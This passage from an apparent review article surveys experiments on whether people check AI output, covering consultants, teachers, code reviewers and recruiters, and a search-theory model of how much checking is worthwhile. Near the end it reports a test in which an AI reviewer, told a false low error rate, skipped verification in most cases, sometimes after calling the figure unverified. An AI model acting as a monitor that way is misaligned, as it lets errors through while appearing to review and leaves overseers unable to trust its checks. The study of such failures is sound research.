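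The experiment provides less evidence about experience. Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 points less likely to choose the right brand, but that average combines people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether the more senior consultants were better at resisting GPT-4's mistakes or just better at business cases.

These consultants had more at stake than most experimental subjects because their performance could affect their bonuses and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%. The result is therefore harder to dismiss as a lack of effort. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute it to overreliance on AI, which fits the shorter times. But times and final answers don't show how a consultant went wrong. One may have pasted in the files and copied the reply without reading the interviews. Another may have read everything and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it because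 GPT-4's analysis seemed better. Only the first was rubber-stamping and would necessarily have done better by reading the material.

The size of the fall also depends on the researchers' choice of a single case that they knew GPT-4 would get wrong. The result doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems in ordinary work. Newer models may well solve this case, so a similar test today would need a different one.

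The wrong answers also read better when consultants had used AI. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence on a ten-point scale. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the training materials. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, AI raised the score by about 1.4 to 1.8 points, after adjustment for their earlier work and background. Some graders were consultants at the firm. A partner who judged these recommendations only by how well they were argued, without going back to the interviews, would have found the wrong ones more convincing when AI had helped write them.

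## Teachers correcting the same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared wrong advice from an AI with the same advice from a colleague, in an experiment with 1,339 working schoolteachers in Greece. The experiments with radiologists and consultants didn't make this comparison.

In an online survey, each teacher read one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, along with a list of which of the five answers were correct. The teacher also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. A computer randomly chose which source each teacher saw.

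The 5 was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers then calculated how much of the error remained:

gap = |teacher's mark − true mark|.

A teacher who kept the harsh 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

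Teachers who saw the harsh mark had the same student answers, list, mark of 5 and amount of work under both labels, so any difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance must come from the label. The same holds for the lenient mark. To measure the effect of workload as well, researchers would have to vary both the label and the workload in one experiment. The teachers could work out the true mark by counting the correct answers, so accepting the 5 would have saved them little effort.

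| | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work worth 8, marked 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Work worth 2, marked 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

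Either way, the effect is modest. If the extra 0.30 points came entirely from teachers who kept the 5 instead of giving an 8, that would mean one more such teacher in ten. The gap could also come from many teachers who each corrected the mark a little less. We can't tell which from an average, so the gap can't be converted into a miss rate.

Most of the teachers' failure to correct the mark had little to do with the label. Even when the mark came from a colleague, they removed on average only a little over half of the three-point error if it was harsh, and about a third if it was lenient. Some may have had their own reasons for the marks they gave, such as giving credit for effort. Every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5 before marking the work, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap came from that suggestion.

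### How firmly the result depends on harshness

The result for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out a label effect, because its confidence interval includes an increase of 0.30 points, the same as the estimate for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed all the teachers together. But a rough calculation from the two separate estimates, treating them as independent, gives a difference of 0.41 points with an interval of about −0.15 to 0.96. The evidence for a label effect with harsh marks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect depends on harshness.

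*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the experiment's registration from December 2024, describes a plan to recruit 600 teachers and compare an AI label with a human one. The public entry doesn't mention the direction of the error, so the split between harsh and lenient marks may not have been planned, although part of the registration is private. Averaged over harsh and lenient marks, the published label effect would be only about 0.1 points, too small to tell apart from zero.

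Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes the grader look competent. After marking, the teachers rated the grader on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility, on a scale from −5 to 5. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label effect with harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%.

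The average ratings don't fit well with the idea that harshness makes a grader seem competent. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but the gap was smaller when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues take the smaller gap as evidence for the idea. However, they also report that the direction of the error changed teachers' opinion of the colleague but not of the AI. Harshness seems to have lowered their opinion of the colleague without raising their opinion of the AI. For the AI and the colleague combined, the average ability rating was 0.67 for harsh graders and 1.03 for lenient ones.

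The 73% figure has a similar problem. If teachers corrected the AI less because they thought it less able, then those who thought better of a grader must have corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent grader. The teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have chosen ratings that justified it.

Other explanations are possible. Teachers may assume that an AI follows a strict marking scheme and so hesitate to overrule it, or they may know from experience that colleagues sometimes mark too hard. The experiment tested neither idea. In another registered study, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), the same researchers plan to show teachers AI marks of varying strictness, which would be a better test of whether harshness matters.

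### Who deferred to the AI, and what they thought of it

With harsh marks, the label effect was larger among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who rated themselves highly on technology (0.49) and humanities teachers (0.53). The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less at ease with technology and science teachers.

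These comparisons are weaker than they look. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. They also examined many characteristics, so a few chance findings are likely. Younger teachers may be more confident with technology, so several of the results could describe the same people. The safest conclusion is that education and confidence with technology gave no visible protection. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference either, whereas experience did make a difference among the radiologists reading mammograms.

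The teachers had little enthusiasm for AI grading. On the same scale from −5 to 5, their average answer was 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it grade, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. Still, 48% used AI to prepare lessons at least once a week. Of the teachers who wrote comments expressing reservations, three in four raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI would take account of a student's illness or family circumstances, and one in four raised technical limits.

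Megalokonomou told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way". The first half fairly describes the teachers as a group, but the published averages don't show that the most distrustful teachers deferred more, because the sceptics and the teachers who kept the AI's 5 could be mostly different people. A teacher may also object to AI grading on moral grounds and still expect the AI to count correct answers accurately.

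The experiment used an imaginary student, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. The typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes. Teachers might check a mark more carefully if a real student could challenge it, and less carefully if they had a stack of sixty exercises and no answer key.

### Changing the label on code

Code review is a close comparison because researchers can plant a mistake and ask a developer to accept or reject it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a code change and decide whether to accept a suggested revision. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision supposedly came from a human or an AI.

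Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical support for an effect of the label, or for a larger effect in complex code. The stated source of wrong advice also made little difference in the earlier experiment with physicians. The developer experiment could have missed a small effect of the label, though it did detect an effect of code complexity.

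Other studies have measured how an AI label affects opinions of the code's author. Gai and colleagues, in the working paper *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), had 1,026 engineers assess identical Python code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

That penalty may disappear where nearly everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The AI label had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. The results rule out a competence penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. Almost all of the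 engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code, whereas the penalty in Gai and colleagues' study came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted it.

The lack of an effect could be partly because engineers overlooked the label, which appeared in the short message accompanying the code. Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each engineer had noticed it. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written responses to AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 other responses. The same engineers did respond to a label about seniority, rating identical code lower for quality, readability and security when it supposedly came from a junior engineer instead of a very senior one.

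Butler and colleagues report ratings and comment counts but not how many bugs the engineers caught, so the study can't show whether the label changed the share of bugs they missed. The comment count is also a weak measure of scrutiny. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

Developers in another experiment looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-generated. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files that people had written before modern AI coding tools were available. Some files had a passage labelled as AI-generated. The increase in viewing time was largest for more complex code. For one 25-line passage, it was about 15 seconds, or 60%.

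However, the length of their eye movements didn't change. Khojah and colleagues interpret short movements as line-by-line reading and long ones as skimming, so they conclude the participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly. They didn't measure whether anyone found more of the planted faults. The extra time could still be useful, because in earlier research they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

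The AI label also contained the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, which may explain some of the extra time. Fourteen participants said they had used this instruction in their review, and some repeatedly compared it with the code. A human-written specification might have prompted the same comparison. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the AI label, researchers would need to show the same instruction above code labelled as human work.

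### Changing what people know about a text

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference and gave them a financial incentive to get their edited abstract accepted. Some abstracts were written by people and others by AI, and only some participants were told the source of theirs.

Participants who didn't know the source edited the AI abstracts less, apparently because they found them more readable. Participants who knew the source edited both kinds of abstract about equally, mostly because they edited the human-written ones less. The AI label had only minor effects. Every label was true, so the experiment compares knowing the source with not knowing it, rather than an AI label with a human label on the same text. If reviewers edit AI drafts lightly because the drafts read well, telling them that an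 AI wrote the text may make little difference.

Readers can also become harsher when they suspect that AI wrote something. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese student paper with a fictitious report from AI-detection software. Teachers whose report showed 87% AI content gave the paper lower marks than those whose report showed 7%, and thought less of its originality, language and logical structure.

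Those teachers may have been punishing suspected cheating, which is less of an issue when an employer has approved the AI system that drafts the work. They also relied on a machine to identify who wrote the paper, so their lower marks for supposed AI writing may themselves be an example of automation bias. Nor are the harsher marks evidence of closer reading, because teachers rated the paper's logic as weaker when the report gave a high percentage, even though the logic was the same in every group.

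## Recruiters working with more and less accurate AI

The labelling experiments kept the work the same and changed who had supposedly produced it. When an organisation upgrades its AI system, the source stays the same but is right more often. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, appears to be the most direct test of whether people then check less. Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with management consultants, hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each judged 44 job applications, most of them with help from an AI system.

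The recruiters believed they were screening applicants for a software engineering job. They were told to consider only mathematical ability, decide whether to interview each applicant, and rate their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. They could select as many applicants as they liked. They earned their usual rate for one hour, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua built the applications from data on real people whose numeracy had been tested in an OECD survey of adult skills, so he could check the recruiters' decisions. A decision was correct if the recruiter selected someone above a set level of ability or rejected someone below it.

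He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of about 45. One group had no AI, and the second had an AI that was right about 75% of the time. The third had one that was right about 85% of the time. The fourth received the true answers, presented as recommendations from an AI that was right more than 99% of the time. All the recruiters with AI knew how accurate theirs was. In an earlier experiment, about 400 software engineers had competed to predict numeracy from the same survey. The 85% AI was the best of their algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. The errors these two AIs made were therefore real mistakes by algorithms, whereas most of the experiments with doctors used errors that researchers had chosen.

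The first 12 applications were for practice. Recruiters judged four alone and eight with their AI (the group without AI judged all 12 alone), and after each decision they learned whether it was correct. The other 32 counted towards the bonus and came with no feedback. The screen showed the applicant's name and buttons that each opened a section of the CV, and the software recorded clicks and time spent as measures of effort. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 scored decisions.

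### Time, clicks and correct decisions

The table gives the averages for recruiters without AI and the estimated effect of each AI, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | +3.1 points (1.5) | +2.1 points (1.4) | +12.5 points (1.8) |
| Accuracy including confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | +0.29 (0.13) | +0.08 (0.12) | +0.76 (0.13) |
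| Seconds per application | 20.2 | +10.0 (2.8) | −1.4 (1.7) | −1.4 (1.7) |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | +0.66 (0.43) | +0.17 (0.39) | +0.06 (0.45) |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, about 30 seconds, than those with the 85% AI, who spent about 19. The difference is far too large to be chance. Recruiters without any AI spent only 20 seconds, so the gap arose mostly because the weaker AI slowed people down, perhaps because they had to weigh both the application and a recommendation they didn't trust.

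Recruiters in all the groups opened about the same number of sections, which is also evidence against a simple explanation based on lost effort. The difference in sections opened between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Recruiters may have spent the extra ten seconds reading more closely or hesitating. That extra time fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to 8 in the second, so even the weaker AI might not slow people down for long.

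The evidence that the 75% AI led to better decisions is much weaker. On the right-or-wrong measure, its advantage over the 85% AI was one percentage point, about a third of an application out of the 32 each recruiter judged (p = 0.52). On the ten-point measure, the advantage was 0.21 points, which is clearer but still borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and accuracy in the first four rounds).

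The ten-point measure combines the recruiter's decision with their confidence in it. For an applicant who deserved an interview, an "extremely confident" yes scored 10, the least confident yes scored 6, the least confident no scored 5, and an "extremely confident" no scored 1. Switching from the least confident wrong answer to the least confident right one therefore added one point, as did becoming one step more confident in a right answer. The 75% group could have gained its 0.21 points almost entirely through better-placed confidence, which matters little to an applicant who only gets a yes or no. Dell'Acqua says both measures were registered in advance, though the registration was under embargo.

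On average, recruiters with AI decided correctly 5.9 points more often than those without it. Most of that gain came from the perfect AI, and the 85% AI's advantage over no AI could be due to chance. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, claims they did worse. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is a fair description of the differences in time spent but not of the differences in accuracy.

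The 85% AI made ten fewer errors per hundred applications than the 75% AI, but recruiters who used it did not do clearly better. A rough confidence interval for the right-or-wrong measure runs from a two-point advantage for the 85% group to a four-point advantage for the 75% group. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the better AI made decisions worse, but good reason to think that most of its extra accuracy was lost during review.

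### Recruiters who overruled good advice

Reviewers can err by accepting wrong recommendations or by rejecting right ones. In a blog critique of the paper, the economist Collins emphasises the second error. Recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied its every recommendation. He concludes that for a simple prediction task like this one, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to keep them attentive.

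Recruiters working with the perfect AI agreed with about 85% of its recommendations, even though they had been told that it was almost never wrong. They were therefore not simply accepting whatever it recommended, and each time they overruled it, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Dell'Acqua reports both how often recruiters agreed with each AI and how often they were right, so the two kinds of failure can be roughly separated for the imperfect AIs too. With the 85% AI, both figures were about 74%. For every 100 recommendations, recruiters must therefore have accepted about 67 of the 85 right ones and 7 of the 15 wrong ones, which means they missed nearly half of the AI's errors. Recruiters agreed with only 53% of the 75% AI's recommendations. By the same calculation, they must have accepted about 52 of the 75 right ones and only one of the 25 wrong ones.

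Taken literally, these figures mean that recruiters missed about 5% of the weaker AI's mistakes and 48% of the better one's. The 5% is hard to believe. People who got 72% of decisions right on their own are unlikely to have caught nearly every mistake the AI made, especially as the mistakes were supposed to be on close calls. It is also unclear why they agreed with the AI so seldom, since a recruiter who ignored it and was right 72% of the time would have agreed with it in about 61% of cases by chance. These calculations may be off if the AI's accuracy on the scored applications wasn't 75%, or if the experiment recorded agreement in some other way. The figures do suggest that recruiters accepted a larger share of the better AI's mistakes, but they don't show how much larger.

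Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters became less accurate by following the 85% AI more often. The estimate isn't significant when answers are scored as right or wrong, and it depends on the assumption that the AI recruiters used affected their accuracy only through how often they followed it. That assumption can't be correct, because the two AIs gave different advice.

### Why a better system could lead to worse decisions

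Dell'Acqua's explanation is a simple model of a reviewer who has to decide when checking is worth the trouble. The AI's output leaves the reviewer with some probability *P* that the applicant is good enough. She can then act on that probability, or she can pay a cost *C* to check, which in the model always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and *C* lies between 0 and ½. She checks only if

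*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*.

Suppose that *C* is 0.1. If the AI's output makes her 95% sure that the applicant is good, selecting the applicant without checking gives her an expected payoff of 0.95. Checking would make her certain, but subtracting *C* would leave only 0.9, so she selects the applicant without checking. If she is only 70% sure, she checks, because 0.9 is more than 0.7.

A more accurate AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1. This makes the recruiter's unchecked decisions more reliable, but she also checks fewer decisions. The table applies his equations to a case where half the applicants are good enough and *C* is 0.1.

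| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications checked | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

With a useless AI, the reviewer checks every application and makes no mistakes. As the AI improves, she starts to skip applications and misses some of the AI's errors. Mistakes peak when the AI is about 85% accurate and then fall, because an almost perfect AI leaves few errors for her to miss. Her choices are rational from her own point of view, since each check she skips would have taken more effort than it was worth to her.

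The experiment's results match only some of the model's predictions. Recruiters spent less time with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI. Under the model, people with no AI should make the best decisions because they check everything, but in the experiment they made the worst. The mismatch arises because the model assumes that checking always gives the right answer. Recruiters who had only the application were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

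Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification and argues that a more realistic model would keep the tension between accuracy and effort. But the simplification strongly affects another of his results. In the model, underrating the AI never makes people's decisions worse, because it only leads them to check more, and checking can't go wrong. The recruiters who overruled the perfect AI show how distrust can do harm when people's own judgement is worse than the advice they reject.

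*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In this model, a worker divides limited capacity between doing each project well and taking on more projects. As long as she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises her total output, because she spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. Output can fall only if she overrates the AI and withdraws too much effort. This result is compatible with Dell'Acqua's model, which measures the accuracy of each decision rather than the number of successful projects. A reviewer could complete more projects successfully with a better AI and still make more mistakes per decision.

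### What else could explain the difference

The recruiters with the 75% and 85% AIs received different descriptions as well as different recommendations. According to Collins, the 85% AI was described as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the company was "very pleased" with it. The 75% AI was described as having performed "well" with "some" mistakes, and the company was "pleased". He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the recruiters were responding to the wording instead. If so, a company might keep its reviewers alert by describing a good system more modestly. The experiment can't test this, because the wording and the numbers always changed together.

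Practice was unlikely to override the descriptions, because most people couldn't have worked out from eight applications which system they had. On average, the 75% AI would have made two mistakes in those eight and the 85% AI about one. If mistakes fell at random, roughly a tenth of the recruiters with the 75% AI and a quarter of those with the 85% AI would have seen none.

The better AI's remaining mistakes may also have been harder to catch. An algorithm that gets the easier applicants right will mostly fail on people whose CVs are misleading about their numeracy, and those CVs could mislead a recruiter too. So some of the loss could have occurred even if both groups had tried equally hard. Comparing how recruiters without AI judged the applicants each algorithm got wrong would help settle this.

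Lack of time probably wasn't the cause. Even the slowest group would have needed only about 22 minutes for 44 applications, out of a paid hour that also had to cover the instructions and a questionnaire. But the stakes were low, because the recruiters could lose only part of a $20 bonus. No employer would later ask them to explain a bad hire, so they were only partly accountable. Judging numeracy from a thin CV is also an odd task for a recruiter. The job advertisement warned them that there wasn't much information about each candidate and told them to "just do your best".

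Dell'Acqua attributes the 75% AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who reported considerable experience in recruitment, this AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. The perfect AI raised it by 10.9 points among experienced recruiters and 16.8 points among the rest. He suggests that experts think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is always right. That is plausible, and more experienced radiologists were also better at resisting wrong suggestions. But the 2.7-point difference between the two groups' gains from the 75% AI is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. The recruiters also rated their own experience, and only after finishing the task.

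Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before spent 16 seconds longer per application with the 75% AI than without AI, while those new to such advice spent 7 seconds longer. Familiarity with AI evidently doesn't necessarily make people complacent. According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. But their advantage over the group without AI was about three points in both halves of the scored applications, so any such learning must have happened during practice.

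### Later experiments that varied how reliable the AI seemed

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and the HBS AI Institute still cites the study as a working paper. Collins expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate, because the two treatments were so similar and the p-value was so close to 0.05. He thinks the difference in time is more likely to replicate.

The closest later test supports his finding about time. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw 30 statements, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, calculated from GPT-4o's output. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when that probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

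This loss of effort was too small to cancel out the benefit of better information. Participants were more accurate when the AI was more certain, and a second experiment confirmed that people did better with the AI's probabilities than without them. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with Dell'Acqua's finding that a less precise AI can be the better partner. But the fact-checkers had a separate probability for each statement, so they could focus their effort on the statements where the AI was unsure. The recruiters knew little more than the AI's average accuracy, and they couldn't use a figure like 85% to decide which applications to open.

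The fact-checkers also rejected too much good advice. When the AI's probability was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information, since they gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight. The participants were members of the public working for small sums, so professionals in their own field might have better grounds for their confidence. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, even the best division of labour between people and AI would barely beat the AI alone, though no participants worked with the newer model.

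*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate of a generative AI tool. The 577 American participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They could then bid for the chance to use it themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.

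Participants clearly noticed the errors but didn't react very strongly. If the tool had worked as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams also made no significant difference, although a failure on a simple one might seem more alarming. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and participants never had to find a mistake in its output, so it can't show whether people who see fewer errors from a generative AI then check its drafts less carefully.

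## How much checking is worth doing as AI drafts improve

The recruiters who spent less time per application when their AI was more accurate weren't necessarily careless. A better system leaves fewer errors to find, so each minute of checking prevents less harm. To judge whether they checked too little, we need to know how much checking would be best. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher, offers a way to work this out. It uses mathematics from the search theory that B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

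### When a check pays for itself

In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, which is the draft error rate. The reviewer decides in advance to spend *V* minutes checking. If the draft contains an error, her chance of finding it in that time is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *k* is 5 minutes, she finds the error within five minutes 63% of the time and within ten minutes 86% of the time.

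Repairing an error she finds takes *R* minutes, while one she misses takes up *c* minutes later, often of somebody else's time. In Lijo's example, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so catching an error saves 590 minutes.

Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error. The first minute of checking has a chance of just under 2% of revealing one, so on average it saves about 11 minutes. The longer she checks, the fewer drafts still hide an error, and the less the next minute is worth. She should stop when another minute of checking would save only a minute of later trouble. That happens when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to

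threshold = *k* / (*c* − *R*) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85%.

The time it takes to get there is

best checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / threshold),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the draft error rate is already below the threshold, checking costs more than it saves.

| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
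| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who follows this rule leaves the same error rate in the finished work whether the system is wrong 10% or 1% of the time. The better system makes her faster, but the finished work improves only once the system is so accurate that she should stop checking.

Meanwhile, her miss rate rises from 8.5% to 85%. An auditor who saw only that figure might accuse her of rubber-stamping, although she is doing as much checking as is worthwhile. She could even approve drafts at the 1% error rate unread, and the net loss would be equivalent to only about four seconds per draft on average, including the harm from the extra errors. A rising miss rate alone is therefore not evidence of complacency.

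In Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiters, a better system could lead to more mistakes because the reviewer had to check fully or not at all. In Lijo's model, the reviewer can instead check a little less.

The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes. If Ruth, the accountant who left her clients' addresses unread, needs a minute to check each address, another minute to correct a wrong one, and 20 minutes to reissue a letter, checking saves her time only when more than about 5% of the addresses are wrong.

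### Trusting the system too much

All of this assumes the reviewer knows the draft error rate. Suppose it is 10% but she believes it is 1%. She checks for 0.8 minutes when she should check for 12.3, and 8.5% of the drafts she approves contain an error, ten times as many as necessary. She saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors waste about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of about 33.5 minutes per draft. This is complacency in the sense defined at the start.

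Overestimating the error rate does much less harm. If the true rate is 1% and she believes it is 10%, she spends 11.5 minutes too long checking each draft, but the extra checking prevents some errors, which reduces the net loss to about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure how good a system is should therefore lean towards checking too much.

An organisation can't tell from time records alone whether a reviewer is complacent, because 0.8 minutes per draft may be enough if the AI makes few errors. It has to measure the error rate by auditing drafts thoroughly.

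Lijo calculates how many audits it would take to justify ending the checks. If the true error rate were exactly at the threshold, the chance that *n* audited drafts would all be clean is (1 − threshold)^*n*. That chance falls below 5% at 352 drafts, so 352 clean audits in a row would support stopping with 95% confidence. The number required is roughly three divided by the threshold, so it grows as errors become more damaging and the threshold falls. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about one time in six.

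An audit is still needed even when a reviewer has found no errors. Someone who spends 0.8 minutes checking each draft catches only about 15% of the faulty ones. If the system made errors in 2% of drafts, more than twice the threshold, that reviewer would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong in 352 drafts.

### What the model leaves out

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer never mistakes a correct passage for a wrong one. It also assumes that she reads for the full time she planned, even if she finds an error early. These assumptions often fail for real drafts. An AI-written letter may contain three errors, for example, and a correction may introduce a fourth.

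The constant escaped-error rate is the most fragile result because it requires every minute of checking to have the same chance of revealing a remaining error. When Lijo tried other patterns, such as errors that are easy to spot early or not at all, the rate changed as drafts improved. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, the best she can do is let through 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty, 0.77% when 10% are, and 0.84% when 2% are, so better systems lead to slightly more escaped errors. A thorough reviewer can catch every error in a draft that is short enough to check completely.

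The effect of over-trust, by contrast, holds for any pattern of discovery. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks more than one who knows it, and never lets through fewer errors.

The example also keeps *k* fixed as the system improves, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. If finding one took ten minutes instead of five, the threshold would double to 1.7%. Checking a system with a 1% error rate would then no longer be worth the time, and 1% of finished work would be wrong, slightly more than under the old system.

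For accountable reviewers, perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that they care about all the harm an error causes. Suppose a reviewer expects to lose only 100 of the 600 minutes an error wastes, because a client or another department will lose the rest. At a 10% error rate, her best choice is to check for about three minutes, which leaves errors in 5.6% of drafts. That is sensible for her, but far too little checking for everyone else. Her choice already reflects the true error rate, so telling her the rate wouldn't help, but making her answer for more of the damage might.

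### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' official filings. Some briefs contained one planted error. Claude could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

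When the instructions gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer checked more as that rate rose. But it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas under Lijo's formula, checking should increase gradually. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line.

Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 drafts from a set with a 30% error rate but told it the rate was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews, it looked nothing up. A wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then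 checked nothing.

Lijo's experiment isn't evidence about people, because it tested a single language model. The model's instructions stated the costs, so its choices mostly show that it could do the arithmetic. It also couldn't get bored or impatient to finish, as human reviewers can. The experiment does show that an inaccurate claim about reliability can disable a review done by software, which matters if a company uses one AI system to check another.

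The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, this puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the organisation in this exercise could reasonably have skipped it.

### Why people miss rare errors

In Lijo's model, a reviewer misses an error only because she stops looking before she finds it. Suppose one reviewer checks drafts with a 10% error rate, where a missed error means 600 lost minutes, and another checks drafts with a 1% error rate, where a missed error means 6,000. By Lijo's formula, both should check for about 12 minutes, and both would miss about 8% of the faulty drafts. If the low-prevalence effect applies to them, the second reviewer will miss more because she rarely sees an error.

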